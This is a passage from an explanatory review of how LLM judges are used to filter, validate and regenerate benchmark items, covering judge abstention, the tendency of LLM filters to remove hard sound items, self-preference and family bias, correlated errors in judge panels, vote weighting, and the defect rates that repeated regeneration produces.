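People can also review more items of the kinds that the judge handles badly. In another of Kim's examples, the judge has a ρ² of 0.8 on one half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other. The most efficient plan takes 33 reviews from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Reviewing both halves at the same rate would take about 101. Kim finds savings of up to 13% when the groups differ more, but also shows that a badly chosen split can more than double the work. A builder with only a rough idea of ρ² in each group might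 as well sample all groups at the same rate.

### Letting the judge abstain

These corrections apply to rates, but a filter has to accept or reject individual items. One option is to use the judge's verdict only when the judge is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) does this with a chain of judges. A cheap model judges each item first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person could then review the item.

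A set of human-labelled items determines the thresholds. For a single judge, the procedure starts with a very strict threshold and uses the labelled items that clear it to calculate an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority. If there are no disagreements, the bound is the same as before, so 29 items are enough to show at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. The procedure then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target.

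The guarantee works with any confidence score, but a poor score will make the system abstain too often. The scores models give when asked directly for their confidence tend to be too high. *Trust or Escalate* instead prompts the model several times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and uses the average probability the model gives to the winning answer. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to 10.

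In a test on pairs of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. When GPT-4 Turbo had to judge every pair, it never reached the target in 1,000 random splits of the data. The chain reached it in 91% of the splits, but gave a verdict on only 56% of the pairs. It gave a verdict on 78% of pairs when the target was 80%, and on only 29% when the target was 95%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably abstain less.

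When defects are rare, a judge that confidently accepts everything can meet a target for overall agreement, so that is the wrong target for a filter. A builder could apply the same procedure to accepted items only and limit the share that are defective. The judge would accept an item only when its confidence was above a threshold, and the rest would go to people or back to the generator. If people found no defects among 300 random items above the threshold, the builder could be 95% confident that at most 1% of such items were defective, as long as the generator and the judge stayed the same.

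## Controlled experiments on the items an LLM filter keeps and removes

A filter can meet its error targets and still distort a benchmark if the sound items it removes differ from the ones it keeps. If language models do worse on the removed items, filtering makes the benchmark easier for the models it is supposed to test. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested this on grammar benchmarks. They preregistered the main analyses, fixing their methods and criteria before seeing any results.

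### Sentence pairs and the people who judged them

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The benchmark labels one of them acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Speakers don't always agree with the label. The English benchmark BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as the acceptable sentence and "James is apt to flee from" as the unacceptable one, but only half of the people asked preferred the first.

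Tang and Qu used 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 crowdworkers, and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French benchmark, each judged by 12 native speakers. They counted a pair as faulty if no more than half of its reviewers chose the sentence labelled acceptable. This gave 19 faulty English pairs (5.5%) and 112 faulty French ones (6.6%). Some of these pairs may reflect dialect rather than a mistake, so "faulty" means only that the label lacked majority support.

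Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked the pairs in two ways, giving six validators. In forced choice, the model picked the better sentence, and a pair was flagged if the pick contradicted the label. In rating, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair in separate batches, and a pair was flagged if the sentence labelled better didn't score higher. A seventh validator took the majority vote of the three models' forced choices.

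To compare the validators with people, Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's reviewers 1,000 times. After each shuffle, the first one, three or five reviewers formed a human panel. The remaining reviewers supplied the reference label for both the panel and the models.

### High agreement, few faults found

The table shows the English results. Ranges cover the three models.

| Validator | Agreement with the remaining reviewers | Recall | Precision |
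|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Single model, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Three models voting, forced choice | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Single model, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

With forced choice, every model agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but caught less than half as many faulty pairs as one person did. This is possible because agreement also counts sound pairs that are wrongly flagged, while the catch rate counts only faulty pairs. The published rates imply that one person catches about 9 of the 19 faulty pairs but wrongly flags around 40 of the 329 sound ones, making about 50 mistakes in total. Gemini catches about 2 and wrongly flags about 3, making about 20 mistakes. Gemini therefore has the higher agreement, although it leaves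 about 17 faulty pairs in the benchmark.

The models' answers seem to match the textbook answer too closely for this job. A validator that matches the benchmark authors' judgments more reliably than ordinary speakers do will rarely detect cases where speakers disagree with the authors.

The wording of the task made a large difference, though. When the models rated sentences separately, they caught about as many faulty English pairs as one person did and more of the French ones (68–75%, compared with 50% for one person), but they also raised many more false alarms. The forced-choice results were also less extreme in French, where the models caught 38–46% of the faulty pairs. A third prompt, added later, showed the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, which is closer to how benchmark builders usually prompt a filter. With this prompt, the models caught 28–40% of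 the faulty English pairs.

The claim that a model can't replace human reviewers received only a "weak pass" in the preregistered test, which required the best validator's F1 score to be clearly below that of a panel of three people. The best validator, Gemini with ratings, scored 0.25 and the panel scored 0.33. But with just 19 faulty pairs, the interval for the difference ran from 0.30 below the panel to 0.15 above it. The French set has more faulty pairs, but Tang and Qu had decided in advance to exclude it from the verdict if its human judgments were too inconsistent, which they were.

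### The sound pairs that the filter removes

The second experiment doesn't depend on that verdict. Tang and Qu tested ten open models from seven developers on all the pairs, then looked only at the pairs whose labels people supported. They used Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 on the English pairs, for the main filter.

The tested models were 18.9 points less accurate on the sound pairs that this filter flagged than on those it accepted (interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap for the other six validators ranged from 18.2 to 32.1 points. Accuracy was lower on the flagged sound pairs in all 70 combinations of validator and tested model.

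One French pair contrasts "copinages" with the English loanword "plugs". Eleven of the 12 speakers preferred "copinages", the intended answer, but eight of the ten tested models preferred "plugs". Six of the seven validators flagged the pair. Deleting it would remove an item that nearly all the speakers got right and most of the tested models got wrong.

Removing all the pairs the filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. Part of that gain is legitimate, because models also do badly on pairs with wrong labels, which a perfect filter would remove too. Human filtering is therefore a better baseline than random removal. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.9% on the unfiltered French pairs, 91.0% on the pairs that people kept and 94.4% on the pairs that Gemini kept. Its error rate was thus 5.6% on the LLM-filtered version, compared with 9.0% on the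 human-filtered one.

At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models changed order in the rankings, so the filter matters little to a builder who only wants to know which model is better. It matters more to someone asking how close models are to human competence, or which kinds of mistakes they still make.

### Human flags and the Dutch replication

Tang and Qu repeated the analysis with human reviewers as the filter to check whether pairs that any reviewer objects to tend to be harder for models. Sound pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for models than unflagged ones, and those flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. The gap for Gemini's ratings in the same analysis was 19.5 points. Much of the gap is therefore not specific to LLM filters.

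Part of the gap seems to be specific to LLM validators. All seven produced a larger gap than one person did. The forced-choice validators flagged about as many sound pairs as three people did, and the pairs they flagged were 6 to 10 points harder than the ones the people flagged, although one of the four differences could be due to chance. This control wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

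Tang and Qu then ran the same procedure, unchanged, on 756 pairs from a Dutch benchmark, where speakers had rated single sentences instead of choosing between two. The pairs flagged by the main filter were again harder, by 13.4 points, and filtering again raised scores more than random removal did, but by only 1.6 points. The control result was also weaker than before, with the models' flagged pairs clearly harder than one person's for only one of the seven validators.

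| | English | French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the main filter removed | 31 of 348 (9%) | 426 of 1,693 (25%) | 69 of 756 (9%) |
| Extra difficulty of the sound pairs it flagged | 15.7 points | 19.1 points | 13.4 points |
| Average score after LLM filtering, compared with human filtering | No difference | 3.4 points higher | 0.1 points higher |

The filter tended to remove harder pairs in all three languages, but it inflated scores relative to human filtering only in French, where it removed a quarter of the benchmark. This should concern builders whose filters reject an even larger share, as the filters used by Cho and Lee and by Singh and colleagues did.

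Whether the pattern carries over to such benchmarks is less certain. The tested models had at most 9 billion parameters, and one, DeepSeek-7B, scored close to chance on the French pairs. Much stronger models may fail on different pairs. Grammar is also unusual because what speakers accept is the standard, whereas the answer to a database question doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share preferences because they were trained on similar text, but didn't test this directly.

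### Hard items and faulty items

The obvious remedy is to keep the items that models get wrong instead, as *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) does. Of 2,665 questions about Taiwan, it publishes the 1,696 that at least one of seven models answered incorrectly. The paper also checks whether this is unfair to those seven models by selecting questions with six of them and testing the one left out. When left out, mid-ranked models scored about the same as the models used for the selection.

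This kind of selection keeps faulty questions as well as hard ones. A question with a wrong answer key will nearly always be kept, since any model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the original questions had wrong keys and all of them were kept, they would make up about 3% of the published set.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, found the same tension in a benchmark for testing judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. They inspected 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. They dropped the hardest 5% of all pairs. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had six to eight models write tests in four subjects. The models that wrote more broken items also tended to write tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones.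 Many of the tests that looked hard were hard because their items were ambiguous or wrong.

A builder therefore can't use difficulty alone to decide which items to delete. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. That seems right for other benchmarks too, at least for flagged items that models also fail.

### Benchmarks that favour the model that wrote them

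The grammar filter, run by Google's Gemini, helped models in general and gave no extra help to Google's Gemma, whose gap of 18.3 points was close to the average of 18.9. A generator might give models from its own family a more specific advantage, and researchers have looked for one in several ways.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a maths test and a language-understanding test, then take all the tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models, and compared this ratio with the one on a human-made benchmark. Models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, those gains would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

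They also tried to separate the causes. For instance, they measured the effect of wrong answer keys by keeping questions written by people and replacing only the keys with a model's own answers. Wrong keys accounted for about 67% of the advantage in maths and 80% in language, and the rest came from the choice of topics and the style of writing. Wrong keys help the model that wrote them because it is likely to repeat its mistakes on the test and have them marked correct.

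Correcting the answer keys with help from other models, rewording the questions and pooling tests from several generators cut the average advantage from 0.113 to 0.009. Pooling accounted for most of the reduction, partly because it made each model's own questions a small share of the total.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated writing the test from scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and each model translated all the texts into English. The table shows how many places higher each of the three models ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests.

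| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, an independent metric scores | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and scores the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model did both jobs, it ranked itself first every time. The effect mostly disappeared when the source texts were in English, which all three models write fluently and with more variety. In a separate test with chat prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. Benchmark builders working in English will probably see less of this bias than the table suggests.

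RankJudge provides the clearest recent demonstration. GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the original conversations, and it ranked second of 21 judges on them. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first both times.

Other results are weaker or point the other way:

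- In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.95 for finding the right documents on data written by GPT-5-mini and 0.56 on data written by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the only model tested, so Claude's data may just have been harder. There were also only 53 samples per generator.
- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, found an average own-family advantage of just 0.5 points. Individual models ranged from 28 points better on their own family's tasks to 19 points worse. One of them, GLM-5.1, owed its clear lead over the third-placed model to tasks written by its own family.
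- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found almost no advantage for any of four families on a test of spotting anomalies in text. None of them scored highest on the version it had generated.
- Family effects in BenchBench, across about 15,000 items, were "typically modest in aggregate".

An average effect near zero is somewhat reassuring to benchmark builders, but any particular model's score could still be affected. The effect also seems to depend on the task. Wrong answer keys would explain some of that, because the generator has less chance to write its own mistakes into keys that come from running code or querying a database.

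### Judges that favour their own family

When a judge gives its own model's answers high marks, the marks may be accurate. The better experiments account for this by comparing how different judges score the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers in this way. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the gap by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding this information gives little protection. No doctors ranked the answers, so the experiment cannot show whose ranking was best.

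In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. They used older open models from four families, and no judge evaluated its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while the other three judges gave them 54% on average, a same-family advantage of about 8 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's 62% with the 46% it gave other families' answers would overstate the advantage at 16 points, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adjusting for human preferences on a subset didn't reduce it.

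A likely reason is familiarity. In that study, the judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, word for word, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability shrank the measured family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds support by removing differences in style. Each of its ten models chose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences instead of writing its own text. Self-preference vanished once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and for harsh or lenient judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

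Judges still scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model". A benchmark builder can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt.

The remaining studies don't agree on how common the bias is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three did neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with both human labels and unrelated judges, and found a preference for related models in most cases. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made similar adjustments and found no such preference, though it covered only three generators.

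These experiments all test the scoring of answers or selections. They don't measure whether a filter passes more faulty items when a model from its own family wrote them. That is plausible, because a judge may scrutinize a question less when its wording is familiar. But checking whether a question is missing a table depends less on the judge's preferences than ranking medical advice does.

### Choosing a filter from another family

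Many benchmark builders, including ClaimDB's, already filter items with models from companies other than the one whose model generated them. This should remove any preference a judge has for text from its own model family, which can affect rankings. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when the judge was Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6.

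Using a filter model from a different developer doesn't remove preferences that all language models share. Tang and Qu's validators came from three companies and the tested models mostly from others, yet the sound pairs that the validators flagged were harder for every tested model. A Claude filter on GPT's questions could therefore remove the same difficult items as a GPT filter. Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes, so a second company's model will miss some of the wrong answer keys.

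Filtering also leaves the generator's topics and phrasing in the questions that are kept. If the filter's own model family is among those being tested, as it usually is, any remaining preference may just favor a different tested model.

Two inexpensive checks would show how much this matters for a given benchmark. The first is to have people review a random sample of rejected items, then run the tested models on the sound ones. If the models do much worse on these than on the accepted items, the filter has made the benchmark easier. ClaimDB would be a good candidate because most of the claims its judges discarded were probably sound. The second is to recalculate each model's score without the items that models from its own family wrote, as *DynamicMCPBench* did. This requires more than one generator, which is another reason to use several.

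## Panels of judges and repeated regeneration: experiments and theory

Builders who don't trust a single LLM judge often add more judges, or regenerate each draft until the judge accepts it. Both can help, but judges often miss the same defects, and every new attempt is another chance for the judge to accept a defective draft.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A majority vote corrects one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges get that item right. A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, *v*:

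*v* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *r* is 0, the panel is worth all *n* votes, and if *r* is 1, it is worth a single vote. As the panel grows, *v* approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, five judges would have been equivalent to almost 2.0.

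All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error rates. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

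Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on those 179 pairs, and only 2.0 on a dataset with definite answers.

Using judges from different developers only slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

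At Amazon, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got better results from a panel of LLM judges in *SynthAVE*. The benchmark task is to decide whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a colour or weight. A model generated 12,726 descriptions, each with an intended label of "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". Seven models with three prompts each then checked the labels, making 21 judge configurations.

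The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote still matched the reference labels about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. The formula for effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap on average, which isn't enough to tell whether a panel will beat its best member.

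The SynthAVE comparison is biased toward the panel, though. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the generator's label as the reference whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel couldn't be marked wrong on those items, which made up 88.9% of the total. An expert's audit of 400 of them suggests that about 2.4% of the accepted labels, or roughly 270, are wrong. If the best single judge was right on half of these, the panel's true lead is about one percentage point instead of three.

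The same counts show how well the panel would work as a filter for wrong labels. It contradicted 1,416 of the generator's labels, and an expert found 946 of those wrong, a precision of 67%. Adding the 270 or so wrong labels the panel missed gives a recall of about 78%. A second expert, who relabelled the 400 audited items without seeing the first expert's verdicts, found fewer missed errors, which would put recall nearer 89%. The paper reports 98% precision and 95% recall for detecting bad labels, but these counts don't seem to support either figure.

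For a panel on a fixed budget, varying the model probably helps more than varying the prompt. In SynthAVE, errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

### Letting a minority reject

A majority vote is a poor rule when every judge is too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People labelled all of the roughly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Fourteen models then judged these comments. Most passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

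With judges like these, a rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance. If a judge rejects 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones, an invalid comment is about six times as likely to be rejected as a valid one. An acceptance hardly distinguishes them, because the judge accepts 75% of invalid comments and 96% of valid ones. If 14 such judges made independent errors, a comment that three rejected and 11 accepted would be invalid 57% of the time, yet a majority vote would keep it.

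Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges do. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. They chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a benchmark builder would need human labels to set it for another task.

The veto is better than a majority vote but still weak. In a set of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, it would catch 23 of the invalid comments but also reject about 42 valid ones, lowering the defect rate from 7.5% to 5.6%. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments on its own and passed 83.8% of the valid ones. In the same set, it would lower the defect rate to 4.3% but reject about 150 valid comments. A builder who can easily replace rejected items might well prefer that one strict judge to all 14.

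Lowering the threshold further also has limits. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so even letting a single judge veto a comment would not have caught them. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since the judges unanimously passed only about 58% of them.

Jain and colleagues also estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 percentage points, and the veto by up to 2.8. They then fitted a regression that applies the sensitivity and specificity correction to all 14 judges at once, using the human labels to estimate the judges' error rates. With five labelled datasets, one for each of five feedback-writing models, the reported maximum error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points.

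The improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 is probably exaggerated, because the 2.8 is the largest of six errors while the 1.2 is an average of six. Each error in that average comes from fitting on five datasets and testing on the remaining one. The labels also took a lot of work, about 200 hours for five of the six datasets. The regression estimates how many comments are bad without identifying them, so it can help a builder compare generators but can't be used to remove bad comments from a benchmark.

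### Weighting judges instead of dropping them

If a builder has human labels, the obvious use is to find the best judges and drop the rest. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping the weak ones and using the labels to decide how much each vote should count. In the simplest model, where the judges' errors are independent and sound and defective items are equally common, a judge that is right with probability *p* gets the weight

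log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote and makes it as useful as a judge that is right 70% of the time.

Suppose one judge is 90% accurate and two others are 70% accurate. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weak judges together cannot outvote the strong one, and dropping them wouldn't change any verdict. They still help to identify the items that a person should check. If all three judges call an item sound, the probability that it is sound is 98%, but if only the strong judge does, the probability is 62%.

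Li also proves that, with perfectly estimated weights, adding a judge can't make the predicted probabilities worse on average. The proof doesn't cover verdicts. On one dataset, the five best judges were right 79.3% of the time before any recalibration of the probabilities, compared with 73.9% for all 38 weighted together.

The experiments meant to support keeping every judge are hard to trust. On the same dataset, recalibrating a plain majority vote raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 100%. Recalibration only adjusts one score and adds no information about individual items, so this jump suggests that nearly all the correct answers had the same label and the procedure learned to predict it. Li's finding that about 30 labels are enough depends on these experiments, though the mathematical argument does not.

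Real judges also violate the assumption of independent errors. Kohli tried weighting the nine judges by accuracy, and also tried a method that estimates their error rates from their disagreements. Neither recovered more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weighting can reduce the influence of a bad judge, but no positive weights will reveal a defect that every judge misses.

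A single weight per judge also does not distinguish acceptances from rejections. For judges like those in *Beyond Consensus*, a builder would do better to estimate two error rates per judge, one on sound items and one on defective ones. Estimating the second rate requires labelled defective items, which are usually scarce.

More elaborate ways of combining votes need still more labels. For example, a builder could use the labelled data to check how often items with each pattern of votes were defective. Seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 patterns, and a third verdict raises that to 2,187. With 300 labels, most of those patterns would have no examples, and each new judge would leave fewer labels per pattern.

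In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested this trade-off with seven judges, four datasets and between 20 and 800 labels for fitting. Simple weighting and averaging methods had a lower prediction error than the lookup tables in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11. When Zhu and colleagues used separate labels to choose how many judges a table should include, they chose, on average, between about 1.5 and 4 of the seven. The other judges may have carried useful information, but there were too few labels to learn how to use it.

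The tables did best on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges' votes. A weighted sum can't represent such a rule, and neither could the table with only 16 labels, because those labels didn't cover most of the vote patterns. Once the labels covered every pattern, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061. The four real datasets showed no sign of such a strong dependence on combinations of votes.

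With a few hundred labels, simple weights are therefore the sensible default. Zhu and colleagues suggest using about a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose among the fitted versions. The final held-out set requires additional labels.

### Regenerating until the judge accepts

Regeneration can raise the defect rate among accepted items even though the judge applies the same standard to every draft, because some items are harder to write than others and those are regenerated more often. If all planned items were equally difficult to write, the defect rate among accepted items would be the same after one attempt as after five.

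Suppose a builder plans 10,000 items. For 90% of them, the generator writes a sound draft 95% of the time. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the source document is confusing, and only 20% of their drafts are sound. The judge accepts 90% of sound drafts and 20% of defective ones. The generator writes a fresh draft after each rejection, without seeing the judge's comments.

| Attempt | Drafts | Share of drafts that are defective | Accepted | Defects among those accepted | Defects in the benchmark so far |
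|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 12.5% | 8,125 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1,875 | 31% | 1,275 | 9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 600 | 59% | 290 | 25% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 310 | 75% | 117 | 40% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 193 | 79% | 67 | 45% | 5.2% |

The judge is equally accurate on every attempt, but the drafts it receives get worse. Most easy items pass on the first attempt, so by the fifth, nearly all the remaining drafts are for hard items. After one attempt, 3.1% of accepted items are defective, and after five attempts, 5.2% are. With unlimited attempts, the defect rate would approach 5.7% overall and 47% among hard items.

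Stopping after one attempt, however, would leave out two thirds of the hard items and make the benchmark easier. Five attempts raise the number of sound hard items from 180 to about 463, but they also raise the number of defective ones from 160 to about 412. A stricter judge improves this trade-off far more than extra attempts do. If the judge accepted only 5% of defective drafts, 1.6% of the benchmark would be defective after five attempts.

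Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each programming problem and kept the first that passed the standard tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether that solution was correct. One faulty solution, which was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

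The share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, and on the harder problems that remained, they were more likely to produce a wrong solution that passed. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

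Repeated regeneration also has an accuracy ceiling that more computing can't raise. Suppose 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are correct, while a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first try. More attempts by the weak model can fill in missing answers, but they can't make its accepted answers as reliable as the strong model's. A better generator or judge may therefore help a benchmark builder more than a higher limit on attempts.

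These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would solve many of the same problems on the first try. But the mechanism requires only that some items are harder than others and that the checker misses some defects, whatever the models' ability. The study's checker also never rejected a correct solution, whereas LLM judges often reject sound items and so send more of them back for another attempt.

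Writing several drafts at once, as Cho and Lee did, has the same effect as regenerating after each rejection. Their complex patent questions passed the filter far less often than their simple Wikipedia ones, so the patent questions that passed may contain more defects.

### When the generator sees the judge's comments

Many pipelines return the judge's comments to the generator along with the rejected draft. Dr-CiK does this for supporting documents, with up to five rounds. If the judge identifies a real fault, such as a date that differs between two documents, the next draft is more likely to be sound. But the generator may change only what the judge flagged. It could remove the conflicting date from one document and leave the forecaster without a detail it needs.

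We can add both possibilities to the example. In the first, the comments raise the share of sound drafts for hard items from 20% to 60%, starting with the second attempt. In the second, the comments leave the share of sound drafts unchanged but make defective drafts look better, so the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 20%.

| | No comments | Comments fix faults | Comments hide faults |
|---|---|---|---|
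| Second drafts that the judge accepts | 68% | 78% | 77% |
| Planned items filled after five attempts | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Defects among all accepted items | 5.2% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| Defects among items accepted after the first attempt | 15% | 5% | 26% |

The pass rates are almost identical whether the comments fix the faults or hide them, but the defect rate is twice as high when the faults are hidden. A rise in the number of second drafts that pass therefore doesn't show that the comments are working. The judge can't tell the two cases apart either, because its own error rate changes when the comments hide faults.

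A second judge whose comments never reach the generator would be a useful final check, because the generator can't have adapted to that judge's particular criteria. The two judges may still miss the same errors. Drafts written in response to comments differ from first drafts, so the calibration and held-out sets should include some of these revised drafts. A judge tested only on first drafts could have much lower recall on revised ones.

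### Records that would reveal the problem

The most useful record is the number of attempts each accepted item took. A builder can then draw separate random samples of items accepted on the first attempt and items accepted later, and have people review both without knowing which sample an item came from. In the example, 100 items accepted later would contain about 5 defects if the comments fixed faults and about 26 if the comments hid them. A random sample of 100 items from the whole benchmark would contain about 3 defects in the first case and 7 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

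Builders can also use attempt counts to choose the items most worth reviewing by hand. In the version without comments, items accepted on a second or later attempt make up 18% of the benchmark but contain just over half of its defects. If people reviewed all of those items and removed the bad ones, the benchmark's defect rate would fall from 5.2% to about 2.6%, and the builder would keep most of the sound hard items that regeneration had added.

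Rejected drafts and the judge's comments are also worth saving. If a reviewer finds a defect in an item accepted on the fourth attempt, the earlier drafts and comments show whether the judge flagged the defect and later let it through, or never flagged it. A builder should also record which planned items never passed and what kind of source they came from. In the example, nearly all of the 126 unfilled items are hard, so leaving them out makes the benchmark slightly easier.
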